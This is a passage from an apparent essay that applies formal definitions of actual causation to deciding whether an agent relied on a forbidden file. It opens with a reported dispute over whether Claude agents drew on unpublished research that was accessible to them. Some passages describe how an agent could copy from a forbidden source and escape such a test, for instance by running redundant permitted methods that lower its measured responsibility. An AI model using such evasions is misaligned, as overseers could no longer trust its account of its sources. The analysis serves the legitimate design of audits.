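# Defining "the agent did not rely on X" through formal accounts of actual causation

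## What it would mean for an agent not to rely on something

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome it caused, such as a throw that broke a window. General causation concerns tendencies, as in "smoking causes lung cancer". Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have long tried to define actual causation exactly, mostly to explain outcomes and assign responsibility for them. Their definitions may also help enforce rules about what an agent can use. People who give a task to an agent, whether an employee or an AI system, often forbid it to use something, such as a particular file or channel. Whoever enforces the rule has to decide afterwards whether the agent relied on the forbidden thing, which looks very much like a question about what caused what on one occasion.

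A dispute in the autumn of 2026 concerned such a claim. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that the company's AI model, Claude, had found an unknown enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA data for some 21 hours. In Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a University of Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In an interview in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), Mestre said that the overlap extended to the same genes in the same viruses, and that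 Claude had been able to access project files on Google Drive and messages on Slack. Mestre could not say for certain, however, whether Claude had reached the result through the unpublished research. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

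The two sides were arguing about slightly different things. Mestre pointed to matching content and an opportunity for access, while Anthropic denied two particular routes the content could have taken. Neither point settles whether the agents would have found the system anyway. They might have, since Bot Mutiny also quotes the bioengineer Seth Shipman as saying that "many of us know about these systems". Mestre also complained about a different kind of reliance. He told the interviewer that even if Claude had reached the result with no help from Copenhagen, the work was AI-assisted science and not autonomous discovery, because experts had narrowed the problem and prepared the data beforehand. Even someone with every relevant record would still need to know which of these facts determines whether the agents relied on something.

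### Causal models and the but-for test

Most current definitions of actual cause start from a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how they depend on one another. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, sorts the variables into two groups. Exogenous, or background, variables take their values from factors outside the model. Each endogenous variable has an equation that computes its value from the values of other variables. The model also lists the possible values of every variable. A context is one assignment of values to the background variables. Halpern considers only acyclic models, whose variables can be ordered so that none affects an earlier one. Given a context, solving the equations in that order yields exactly one value for each variable, and these values describe what actually happened.

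The equations have a direction. If the model contains X = U + Y, then changing Y changes X, but we can't infer from this equation what changing X would do to Y. *Pearl on Actual Causation* (Hitchcock 2021), a survey of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definitions, uses the example of a girl, Suzy, who throws a rock at a window. Let ST be 1 if Suzy throws and 0 if not, and let WB be 1 if the window breaks and 0 if not. The model has two equations, ST = 1 and WB = ST. The first is just a value because Hitchcock writes the context directly into the equations. To find out what would have happened without the throw, we replace ST = 1 with ST = 0 and recompute, which gives WB = 0, so the window doesn't break.

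Replacing a variable's equation with a value in this way is an intervention. It changes things downstream of the variable and leaves everything upstream alone. Suppose an agent reads a file because it is short of time. If we set "reads the file" to 0, the agent is still short of time but has not read the file, and the model then has to specify what the agent would do in that situation.

Under the but-for test, an event is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. In a model M with context u, X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y if both actually hold and setting X to some other value x′ would change the value of Y. In Halpern's notation, with φ for the outcome, the second condition is (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′]¬φ for some x′, meaning that φ is false when X is set to x′. Lawyers have long used the test, and critics have known for nearly as long that it fails. Hitchcock traces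 the objection to 1925.

As a test for a prohibition, the definition would be that the agent did not rely on X if X was not a but-for cause of the result. The but-for definition was not made for this purpose. Hitchcock requires an adequate model to give the values that variables actually took and to imply only true counterfactuals. A complete log can confirm the actual values, but it does not contain what the agent would have done had things gone differently, and every but-for judgment depends on that.

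### Three choices hidden in "rely on X"

Actual causation relates events, and a file is not an event, so before anyone can apply the test, X has to be specified as something that happened. X could be the act of access (the agent opened the file) or the content obtained (the file held a particular answer, and that answer reached the agent). An agent may open a file and take nothing from it, or it may learn everything in the file from a copy without ever opening the original. A "do not read" rule is about access, while a "do not use" rule seems to be about content, although the people who write such rules seldom specify this, presumably because access and content usually go together. They have to be considered separately in the enzyme dispute, where Claude's access to Mestre's working files and the overlap between two sets of genes are different facts supported by different evidence.

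The effect is also unsettled. It could be what the agent did, the answer it gave, or its success. Suppose an agent finds "0.5" in the file, while its own calculation would have produced "1/2". Reading the file changed how the answer was written but not whether it was correct. Or suppose the file is wrong and the agent copies it. Under a test that looks only for causes of success, the agent did not rely on the file, because it did not succeed. That seems wrong, since the agent copied its answer from a forbidden source. Taking the agent's conduct as the effect avoids this problem, but then almost any influence on conduct counts, including a moment's delay while the file opened. The definition does require cause and effect to be distinct variables, so reading the file does not count as a cause of itself.

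The counterfactual must also specify what would have taken X's place. "If the agent had not read the file" might mean that it read nothing, that it read some other file, or that it asked a colleague. If X is the file's content, there are even more possible replacements. Suppose an agent copies whatever it finds in the file and calculates the answer only if the file is blank. The file holds the right answer, so the agent succeeds. If the file had been blank, the agent would have calculated the answer and still succeeded. If the file had held a wrong answer, the agent would have copied it and failed.

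The but-for test needs only one alternative value that changes the outcome, so the content counts as a cause of success here if the model allows the value "wrong answer". If the model allows only "right answer" and "blank", the content does not count. The agent is the same in both models, but the set of permitted changes differs. Permitted changes are the alternatives to what happened that a test of reliance may consider, and the phrase "rely on the file" does not specify them. In the enzyme dispute, one could imagine that the Copenhagen team had never used Claude, that it had used Claude without connecting its files, or that its notes had recorded a different and mistaken result. These are three different tests, and they might give different results.

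### Seven cases

We can compare definitions with a small example. An agent must deliver the correct answer to a problem. It can calculate the answer or read it in a file, but a rule forbids reading the file. Let R be 1 if the agent reads the file, W be 1 if it calculates the answer, and Y be 1 if it delivers a correct answer, with each variable 0 otherwise. "R or W" is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and "not R" is 1 when R is 0.

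Some cases need more variables. FR is 1 if the answer the agent delivers comes from the file, and FW is 1 if it comes from the calculation. M1 and M2 stand for two permitted methods that both give the correct answer. C is 1 if the file holds the correct answer, and L is 1 if a log, which the agent may read, holds it. The last column shows whether reading the file is a but-for cause of success.

| Case | Equations | What happened | After setting R to 0 | Is reading a but-for cause of success? |
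|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Sole source | Y = R | R = 1, Y = 1 | Y = 0 | Yes |
| (b) Agreeing sources | Y = R or W | R = 1, W = 1, Y = 1 | Y = 1 | No |
| (c) File used first | FR = R; FW = W and not R; Y = FR or FW | R = 1, W = 1, FR = 1, FW = 0, Y = 1 | FR = 0, FW = 1, Y = 1 | No |
| (d) File read but unused | FW = W; FR = R and not W; Y = FR or FW | R = 1, W = 1, FW = 1, FR = 0, Y = 1 | FW = 1, FR = 0, Y = 1 | No |
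| (e) Calculation skipped | W = not R; Y = R or W | R = 1, W = 0, Y = 1 | W = 1, Y = 1 | No |
| (f) Switch between permitted methods | M1 = R; M2 = not R; Y = M1 or M2 | R = 1, M1 = 1, M2 = 0, Y = 1 | M1 = 0, M2 = 1, Y = 1 | No |
| (g) Indirect source | L = C; Y = L | R = 0, C = 1, L = 1, Y = 1 | No change, since R is already 0 | No |

The but-for test was designed for cases like (a), where the agent has no other way to get the answer and so fails without the file.

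In case (b), the agent reads the file and also does the calculation. The results agree, and either would have been enough. This is overdetermination. In Hitchcock's version, Suzy and her friend Billy hit the window at the same moment. Without the reading, the calculation still gives a correct answer, so under the test the agent did not rely on the file. By the same reasoning, it did not rely on the calculation either. The agent fails only if both R and W are set to 0. Neither source is therefore a but-for cause of the correct answer, and an auditor who checked them one at a time would have to report that the agent relied on nothing.

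Case (c) is a worse problem for the test because the file and the calculation do not play symmetric roles. The agent has done the calculation but delivers the answer from the file, and it would have delivered the calculated answer only if it had not read the file. This is preemption, in which one sufficient cause produces the outcome and prevents a backup from producing it. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first, and Billy's would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Halpern observes that the but-for test fails here, though we still want to call Suzy's throw a cause. Similarly, the agent in (c) plainly took its answer from the forbidden file, but it passes the test because the calculated answer was available as a backup.

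The verdict in (c) also changes if we test FR, the delivery of the file's answer, instead of R. Setting FR to 0 while the agent has still read the file leaves FW at 0, because the equation for FW depends on R, and so Y falls to 0. Delivering the file's answer is therefore a but-for cause of success, even though reading the file is not. If the equation were FW = (W and not FR), neither would be a cause. Someone writing these equations for a real agent could easily pick either version without noticing that the choice affects the verdict.

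In case (e), the agent reads the file and therefore does not do the calculation. This may be the most common way of cheating. The equations have the same form as those for Hitchcock's story in which Billy holds back because Suzy is throwing, but would have thrown if she had not. If R is set to 0, the agent does the calculation and still succeeds, so according to the test it did not rely on the file.

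Under the but-for test, a more capable agent will more often count as not having relied on the file, because it could more often have managed without it. A weak agent and a strong one may copy the same answer from the forbidden file, yet only the weak one will count as having relied on it. The same difficulty arises in the enzyme dispute. If the Claude agents would have reported the system even if nobody in Copenhagen had ever opened a conversation with Claude, then under the test they did not rely on the team's work, but that work may still have played a part.

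The verdict in (e) depends on the equation W = not R, under which the agent calculates because it has not read the file. A second agent's behaviour might depend instead on whether it is in a hurry (H = 1 if it is), with R = H, W = not H, and Y = R or W as before. This agent also either reads or calculates and never does both, so its logs might look the same as those of the agent in (e). But if R is set to 0 while H stays at 1, the second agent does not start calculating, so Y becomes 0 and reading the file is a but-for cause. To tell the two agents apart, one would have to take the file away and see whether the agent calculates, because watching them work would not reveal the difference.

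The test also finds no reliance in (d), which seems right if the rule prohibited using the file, because the agent read it but then delivered its own calculation, as it would have done anyway. If the rule prohibited reading the file, the agent broke it as soon as R became 1, and no causal test is needed.

Case (f) is harder to judge. The top of the file names a standard formula. An agent who sees the name applies the formula, and an agent who does not see it runs a simulation. Both methods are permitted and both work. Reading the file changed the method but not the answer, so this is a switch. Under the but-for test, the agent did not rely on the file, and some rule-writers would agree. But the equations of (e) and (f) are nearly the same. Inserting a variable M1 = R between the file and the answer in (e) and renaming W as M2 makes them identical. The cases differ only in what the variables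 mean, since the file supplied the answer in (e) but only pointed to a permitted way of getting it in (f). A test based only on the equations cannot detect that difference.

In (g) the agent never opened the file, so R is 0 and the test for reliance on access is negative. But the agent read a log that contained a copy of the file's content. If X is the content, setting C to 0 makes L and Y 0 too, so the content was a but-for cause of success. The same test on the same events therefore has different results depending on whether X is access or content. Whether the agent did anything wrong probably depends on whether it knew where the log's text came from, which none of the variables represents.

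Other definitions tend to agree with the but-for test when it finds a cause. Halpern proves that a but-for cause is also a cause under all three versions of the definition that he and Pearl developed. The main problem with using the but-for test for causation is therefore that it misses some causes. When used to test for reliance, it can also find reliance where there is none. Suppose that opening the file wakes a sleeping disk, and that the calculation finishes before the deadline only because the disk is awake (W = R, Y = W). Reading the file was a but-for cause of success, though the agent didn't use the answer in it. The influence ran through a side channel, a route by which X affects the agent without the agent using X in the way the rule describes.

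Choosing a different effect corrects only some of the test's errors. If the effect is which method or source the agent used, rather than whether it succeeded, then reading the file makes a difference in (c), where it determines whose answer the agent delivers, and in (e), where it is the reason the agent did not calculate. The test therefore no longer wrongly clears the agent in those two cases. But it also counts (f) as reliance, even though both methods were permitted and the rule-writer may have had no complaint. And it still clears the agent in (b), where the agent does the same calculation and delivers the same correct answer with or without the file.

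## The Halpern–Pearl view: X mattered once other facts are held fixed

Under the but-for test, an agent that copies its answer from a forbidden file did not rely on the file if it had also finished its own calculation, because it would have delivered that calculation without the file. But the agent did not deliver its calculation. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the file, the agent has nothing to deliver and fails, so its success did depend on the file. Halpern and Pearl built a family of definitions on this idea. Roughly, X is a cause of an outcome if, with certain other facts held fixed, the outcome would not have occurred without X. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes theirs as the most influential account of actual causality, though researchers are still finding counterexamples and proposing alternatives.

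Ordinary judgments about causes support the idea. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, describe two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns the house down before fire B arrives, but fire B would have destroyed it anyway. They would still call fire A the cause, and they say many juries would too. They point out that the house's destruction does depend on fire A in slightly different circumstances, for example if firefighters had arrived after fire A but before fire B. But it also depends on fire B if we imagine that fire A never started, so a definition can't admit every circumstance we can imagine. Halpern and Pearl want to admit only those that "do not interfere with active causal processes", and most of the technical work goes into making that phrase exact.

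Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, put the idea more simply: A is a cause of B if A is a but-for cause of B conditional on some other fact that is true. We have to limit which facts can be used. Halpern and Pearl note that, as the philosopher Stephen Yablo showed, any event that happened would otherwise depend on any other. Suppose an employee opened a window and solved a problem. It is true that the employee either did both or did neither. If we hold that fixed and suppose the window stayed shut, then the problem went unsolved. Halpern and Pearl avoid this by holding fixed only the values of particular variables, never a relation between two variables.

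Holding variables fixed also lets us look at one route of influence at a time. In Halpern and Pass's example, gender affects a loan decision through salary and the lender's view of how reliable the applicant is. If we hold perceived reliability at its actual value and change gender, any change in the decision must have come through salary. Someone who objects only to copying from a file could similarly hold fixed the file's other effects, such as how quickly the computer responds.

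### Three conditions

Every version of the definition has three conditions for X = x to be an actual cause of an outcome φ in a model M and context u, where X can be one variable or several.

- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happened.
- AC2: φ depends on X in suitable circumstances.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

Halpern illustrates AC3 with a dropped cigarette that starts a fire. Without AC3, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would together also count as a cause.

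The versions differ only in AC2. The original version, from Halpern and Pearl (2001), sorts the endogenous variables into two groups. Z contains X and, informally, the variables that carry its influence to the outcome, and W contains the rest. We may set the variables in W to any values, including ones they never had. The removal test requires that, for some choice of these values, changing X removes the outcome. Because this test is very permissive, the definition adds a restoration test. With W still at its new values, putting X back must bring the outcome back, and resetting any of the other variables in Z to their actual values must not remove it again.

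The updated 2005 version has a stricter restoration test because the outcome must also stay the same when only some of the variables in W take their new values. Halpern's modified 2015 version instead requires the variables in W to keep their actual values. In the table, w stands for the values given to W, while w* and z* are actual values.

| Version of AC2 | Values allowed for W | Removal test | Restoration test |
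|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | Any | [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ for some x′ and w | [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z*]φ for every subset Z′ of Z |
| Updated (2005) | Any | [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ for some x′ and w | [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*]φ for every subset W′ of W and Z′ of Z |
| Modified (2015) | Actual values only | [X ← x′, W ← w*]¬φ for some x′ and some set W | Always passed |

The modified version needs no restoration test because restoring X, with everything else at its actual value, reproduces what happened, including φ. Halpern calls the combination of W, its values and the alternative value x′ a witness, since together they show the outcome depending on X.

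The modified version is useful for someone auditing an agent because everything in the witness except x′ actually happened, so a sufficiently complete log would contain it. The auditor would still need the equations to work out what would have followed from x′, and would have to decide which variables can be held fixed. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), which uses the modified version, makes this choice explicit by specifying one pool of variables that can be suspects and another of variables that can serve as witnesses.

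### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

To model the story in which Suzy's rock reaches the bottle just before Billy's, Halpern and Pearl use ST and BT for the two throws, SH and BH for "Suzy's rock hits" and "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle", and BS for "the bottle shatters". The equations are:

- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

In the context where both throw, ST = 1, BT = 1, SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1.

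We first test whether Suzy's throw is a cause. If we set ST to 0 and hold nothing fixed, SH becomes 0, BH becomes 1, and the bottle still shatters. If we instead hold BH at its actual value of 0 and set ST to 0, neither rock hits, so BS = 0 and AC2 holds. AC1 holds because Suzy did throw and the bottle did shatter, and AC3 holds because a cause with only one variable is already minimal. Suzy's throw is therefore a cause, and the witness is BH = 0 together with the alternative ST = 0.

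Billy's throw is not a cause. The bottle survives only if SH and BH are both 0. When we set BT to 0, SH stays at 1 because Suzy still throws, and holding SH fixed also keeps it at 1, its actual value. So the bottle shatters whichever of ST, SH and BH we hold fixed. Billy's throw can't be part of a larger cause either. Any set of changes that saves the bottle has to include ST or SH, and each of these is a cause on its own, so AC3 removes BT.

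The older versions give the same verdicts but require more steps. If we suppose that Billy didn't throw, whether the bottle shatters depends on Suzy's throw. If we instead suppose that Suzy didn't throw, Billy's throw passes the removal test but fails the restoration test, because nothing hits the bottle when Billy throws and BH is reset to its actual value of 0.

All of this requires the variables SH and BH. In a cruder model with the single equation BS = ST or BT, Suzy and Billy play identical roles, so no definition based on the equations could tell them apart. Halpern and Pearl conclude that to show which of two events was the cause, the model must contain a variable whose value depends on which one it was. They compare this to a murder trial in which the side the bullet entered from shows who fired it. Similarly, enforcing a rule against using a file would require a record of which source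 the delivered answer came from, not just a record that the agent had both the file and a calculation.

Halpern and Pearl give a second model with no variable like "Suzy's rock hits", because one might object that such a variable already contains the answer. The second model records only whether something hits the bottle at each moment and whether the bottle is already broken. A rock hits when someone's throw arrives while the bottle is intact, and a broken bottle stays broken. Suzy's throw is still a cause in this model, and Billy's still isn't. This is a fairly good reply, because the equations are general facts about rocks and bottles. Perhaps nobody has general facts of that kind about an agent's internal workings.

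### Why Halpern and Pearl changed the original version

The restoration test in the original version was too weak. Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample in which a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires his own gun. The equation is D = (A and B) or C. A loaded B's gun, B did not shoot, and C loaded and fired his own, so A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 and D = 1. C's shot killed the prisoner, and A's loading of B's gun did not contribute to the death because B never fired it.

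Under the original version, A's loading is still a cause. We put B and C into W and suppose that B shot and C did not. The prisoner then dies if A loaded the gun and survives if A did not, so A's loading passes both tests. Under the updated version, we must also check what happens when only some of W takes its new values. If C doesn't shoot and B is left as he was, the prisoner survives even though A loaded the gun, so A's loading fails the restoration test and is not a cause. It is not a cause under the modified version either, because we may not suppose that B shot, and C's shot kills the prisoner whatever A does.

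The same equation fits an agent that downloads a forbidden file, never enters the password to open it, and does its own calculation, though Halpern and Pearl weren't writing about forbidden sources. Let A be downloading the file, B entering the password and C doing the calculation. Under the original version of their definition, downloading the file is a cause of the agent's success. A rule against downloading would apply to this agent, but it would be strange to say the agent relied on the file to get its answer.

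Even the updated version counts too many things as causes. Halpern discusses an example by Brad Weslake in which a lamp is on whenever at least two of three switches are in the same position. Each switch can be at −1, 0 or 1. Switch A is at 1, and B and C are both at −1, so the lamp is on because of B and C. But if B had been at 1, it would have matched A, and moving A to 0 would have turned the lamp off. A's position is therefore a cause under both older versions. It isn't a cause under the modified version, because B can only be held fixed at its actual position, −1.

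An agent might work like the lamp, accepting an answer only when two of its three sources agree. Suppose the forbidden file disagrees with two permitted sources and the agent accepts their answer. Under the updated version, the file's content was a cause of the agent reaching an answer, even though the agent rejected that content. This seems a good reason to prefer the modified version for a prohibition, since an agent should not be guilty because of what would have happened if its permitted sources had been different.

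### The forest fire and parts of causes

The stricter definition has a drawback when two sufficient causes operate together. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest and an arsonist drops a match. Let L, MD and FF be 1 if there is lightning, a dropped match and a forest fire, respectively. If the fire needs both, then FF = L and MD, and each is a but-for cause. If either is enough, then FF = L or MD, and neither is a but-for cause.

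Under the original and updated versions, the lightning and the match are each still a cause in the second case. If we suppose that nobody dropped the match, the fire depends on the lightning. The modified version does not let us suppose this, because the match was in fact dropped. If we remove only the lightning, the forest still burns, whether or not we hold MD fixed. FF becomes 0 only when we change both L and MD, so the cause is the combination L = 1 and MD = 1. Halpern calls each half "part of a cause".

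Halpern proves that if X = x is part of a cause under the modified version, then it is a cause under both the original and the updated versions. The forest example shows the main idea of the proof. We take the match out of the joint cause, put it in W, and set it to 0, the value it had when we changed both. Removing the lightning then prevents the fire, as before. Restoring the lightning must bring the fire back, because otherwise changing the match alone would have prevented the fire, and the lightning would not have belonged in a minimal cause. The converse is false, as switch A in the lamp example shows.

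A rule against relying on a file has to forbid reading the file from being even *part of* a cause of success. Suppose the rule only forbids the reading from being a cause, and the agent reads the file and also calculates the same answer. Under the modified version, the reading is only part of a cause, so the agent has complied. An agent could therefore use a forbidden source without breaking the rule by also using a permitted one that gives the same answer.

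That wording fits how people already use the definition. Halpern remarks that what we call causes in ordinary language often correspond to parts of causes, and *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) notes that we can count every part as a cause. The wording would also be safer under the updated version. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern found an example in which that version also yields a joint cause whose halves are not causes on their own, contrary to what Halpern and Pearl had claimed.

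### What "part of a cause" still misses

In *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name, Rosenberg and Glymour describe a gang leader who shoots someone and an obedient henchman who shoots at the same time. Either shot would kill. The henchman shoots if and only if the leader does. The case resembles the forest fire, except that the leader's shot is a but-for cause, because without it the henchman would not have fired. Since the leader's shot is a cause by itself, AC3 excludes any larger combination that contains it. The henchman's shot alone makes no difference while the leader shoots. The henchman's shot is therefore not even part of a cause, which Rosenberg and Glymour call "a morally intolerable result".

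They accept that the verdict makes sense for machines. If one stuck component forces a second into the wrong state, an engineer should replace the first. Rules about conduct are closer to the murder case. Suppose an agent has a fixed habit of reading the forbidden file whenever it finishes a calculation, and either source would be enough to produce the answer. The calculation corresponds to the leader and the reading to the henchman, so the agent did not break a rule worded in terms of parts of causes. If it had read the file for some unrelated reason, it would have broken the rule, even with the same two sources and the same answer. It's hard to see why anyone would want a rule that depends on this difference.

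The older versions do count the henchman's shot as a cause, because they let us suppose that the leader held back while the henchman fired. So the modified version isn't strictly better for this purpose.

A more detailed model can also change the verdict. In the forest fire example, Halpern adds variables for whether the fire came about through lightning alone, the match alone, or both together. Both "alone" variables were actually 0. If we hold them at 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire, so the lightning becomes a full cause, and so does the match. The same variables would make the henchman's shot a cause. But if we add only "the match alone", with FF = L or "the match alone", then the lightning is a cause and the match is not even part of one. Halpern regards this as a feature, because the variables reflect what the modeller cares about. It is worrying for a prohibition, though.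 If the calculation takes the place of the lightning and the file takes the place of the match, an auditor who recorded only whether the file supplied the answer by itself would have to clear the agent.

Unequal contributions are another problem. In Halpern's pollution example, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If 120 kilograms were needed to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If 50 were enough, the two together are the cause and each is part of it. But if it took 80, only A is a cause under the modified version, because its 100 kilograms were enough and B's 60 were not. B is not even part of a cause, although it supplied more than a third of the pollutant. Under the older versions, B is a cause if A could have dumped 50 kilograms, but not if A could only have dumped 100 or nothing.

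An agent that weighs evidence could be in the same position. If the permitted evidence was enough to convince it and the forbidden evidence alone would not have been, the forbidden evidence is not part of a cause of its conclusion, however much it added. Halpern doubts that the river case has a clear right answer and suggests looking at degrees of responsibility and blame instead.

Too many things sometimes count as causes under this definition. If a bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody poisoned, doing so counts as part of a cause of the drinker's survival. This is one reason Halpern considers adding a ranking of situations by how normal they are.

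### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. If X = x is not a cause of φ, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it is a cause, the degree is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of variables in W that we have to move away from their actual values before φ depends on X. A but-for cause needs no such changes, so k = 0 and the degree is 1.

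"Responsibility and Blame" uses an election with 11 voters as its main example. If the winner gets all 11 votes, no single vote makes a difference. Five other voters would have to switch, making it 6–5, before one more switch would change the result. So k = 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), is 1/6. If the result was 6–5, each of the six winning votes was already decisive, so each of those voters has degree 1.

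The formula gives sensible results for a forbidden file in simple cases. Reading the file has degree 1 if it was the only source of the answer, 1/2 if it was one of two agreeing sources that were each enough, and 1/10 if it was one of ten. Copying from the file while a finished calculation sits unused corresponds to Suzy's throw. Her throw has degree 1 in the detailed model because we only need to hold BH at its actual value, so an agent that copies is equally responsible with or without a backup. Chockler and Halpern point out, however, that one might refuse to consider a case in which Billy throws accurately, Suzy doesn't throw, and Billy's rock still fails to hit. We would then have to suppose that Billy didn't throw, and Suzy's degree would fall to 1/2.

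The degree is not a share of the outcome, so the degrees need not add up to 1. In the 11–0 election the voters' degrees add up to 11/6, and in the 6–5 election the winning voters' degrees add up to 6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives an example in which one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3, all cast for the winner. Their degrees are 1 and 1/2, rather than their shares of the vote, 8/11 and 3/11. Similarly, a degree of 1/2 for the file would not mean that half of the answer came from it.

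The degree measures redundancy, and Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to check how well a system tolerates faults. If a program meets a requirement in three separate states, each state has degree 1/3, and the requirement is still met if any two fail. An engineer therefore wants low degrees, but someone enforcing a prohibition has a different aim, and an agent could exploit the difference by adding redundancy. After reading the file, the agent could run nine permitted methods that agree with the file, which would lower the degree for reading it from 1 to 1/10 without changing how the agent used it. A rule that tolerated small degrees would encourage this. The degree seems more useful for deciding how serious a violation was, once something else has established that there was one.

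The formula also inherits the faults of the original definition. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) notes that Chockler and Halpern based the formula on that definition. In the loaded-gun case, A's loading becomes decisive after two changes (B shoots and C does not), so it has degree 1/3, even though nobody fired the gun. That is twice the degree of someone who voted for the winner in the 11–0 election.

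Chockler and Halpern handle uncertainty with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what the agent believed before acting. In their firing-squad example, one of ten marksmen has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each thinks all ten are equally likely to have it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions, so a marksman who hoped to miss gets the same degree of blame as one who didn't.

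An auditor could use the same calculation with their own probabilities. Suppose the records leave three equally likely possibilities: the agent copied the file's answer and had a calculation in reserve, the file was one of two agreeing sources, or the agent never read it. The degrees are 1, 1/2 and 0, so the expected degree is 1/2. An auditor certain that the file was one of two agreeing sources would get the same figure, so the number alone doesn't distinguish uncertainty about what the agent did from certainty that the file mattered only partly.

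## The production view: X helped bring the result about

A cook used stock from a jar if that stock went into the soup, whether or not there was fresh stock in the fridge. The but-for test and the Halpern–Pearl definitions are instead based on whether the result would have changed, either outright or with other facts held fixed. The philosopher Ned Hall argued in 2004 that "cause" covers two separate concepts, dependence and production. As Lee and Bareinboim explain in *Productive Actual Causation* (2026), an effect depends on a cause if it would have changed had the cause been different, and a cause produces an effect if its influence reaches the effect through a chain of intermediate events. Suzy's throw produced the shattering because her rock broke the bottle, but the shattering did not depend on her throw because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway.

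The word "rely" seems closer to production. An agent that copies an answer from a forbidden file has used the file, whether or not it also had a finished calculation. Its skill at calculating doesn't matter, so a capable agent is no longer judged more leniently than a weak one. In the enzyme dispute, we would ask whether the Copenhagen team's work was a step in producing Claude's report, not whether the agents would have found the system anyway. However, the exact definitions of production were mostly developed for questions of liability and explanation, so applying them to prohibitions is an extension.

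Hall's own version allowed only chains of events that happened, not absences. Beckers and Vennekens (2018), in *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation*, describe a difficulty Hall found with it. Suppose E = C and D, and all three happen, so D helps to produce E. Now suppose we learn that D works by preventing B, which would have prevented E (B = C and not D; E = C and not B). E still happens exactly when C and D do, but the chain from D to E now runs through the absence of B, so D no longer produces E. Whether something counts as a producer then depends on how much detail we include. Beckers and Vennekens avoid this by allowing absences in the chain.

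### Wright's test from tort law

This notion of production matches one that lawyers already had. In the 1980s the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed an alternative to the but-for test, usually called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". As *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) explains it, a condition was a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that all actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without it.

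Wright opposes counterfactual accounts of causation and doubts that causal models can do the job. Beckers replies that we can read each equation in a model as a summary of causal laws, which is what Wright's test needs. A set of values is sufficient for Y = y if the equation for Y gives y whatever values the remaining variables take. X = x is then a direct NESS-cause of Y = y if there is a set of other values, Z = z, that meets three conditions (f_Y stands for the equation for Y):

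- X = x and Z = z actually held: (M, u) ⊨ X = x ∧ Z = z.
- Together they are sufficient: f_Y(x, z, u) = y, whatever the other variables are.
- Z = z is not sufficient without X = x: f_Y(z, u) is not y for every setting of the other variables.

For the agent with two agreeing sources, where Y = R or W, reading the file (R = 1) is enough for success whatever W is, and the empty set is not enough. Reading is therefore a direct NESS-cause, and so is the calculation. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, each was only part of a cause. The obedient henchman's shot is also a NESS-cause, even though the henchman fires only because the gang leader does. The shot would have killed by itself, and it doesn't matter that the leader's shot was also enough. Wright calls this weak necessity, meaning that the cause must be necessary for the sufficiency of at least one set, whether or not other sets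 are sufficient too.

Direct NESS fails on preemption, though. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* shows this with two assassins, and the same problem arises with Suzy and Billy. The bottle shatters if either rock hits it. "Suzy's rock hits" is sufficient by itself, and no set without a hit is sufficient, so her throw is not a necessary member of any sufficient set. The remedy, which Wright also intended, is to count X = x as a NESS-cause of Y = y if a chain of direct NESS-causes leads from the first to the second. Suzy's throw directly causes her rock to hit, and the hit directly causes the shattering. Billy's throw starts no such chain because his rock never hits.

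The chain version has the practical advantage that an auditor needs to know how the steps that happened work, but not what the agent would have done instead. The but-for test gives different verdicts on the two agents with identical logs, because only one of them would have calculated the answer without the file. Under NESS, reading the file is a cause of success for both, since R = 1 is enough for Y = 1 in either model.

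### Switches and the asymmetry condition

Allowing chains makes too many things count as causes. Suppose the first assassin doesn't shoot and the second one kills the victim. In the usual model, the second bullet hits only if the first one doesn't. Not shooting therefore leads to the first bullet not hitting, which, together with the second shot, leads to the second bullet hitting, which leads to the death. As *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* points out, the first assassin's failure to shoot is then a NESS-cause of the death.

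Beckers and Vennekens were worried about switches. An engineer flips a railway switch, so that a train takes the left track instead of the right. The tracks meet again further on, and the train arrives either way. Most people would not call flipping the switch a cause of the arrival. Lee and Bareinboim use an electrical version, in which a switch S sends current through one of two circuits, P and Q, and a light Y is on if either circuit is live:

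- P = S
- Q = not S
- Y = P or Q

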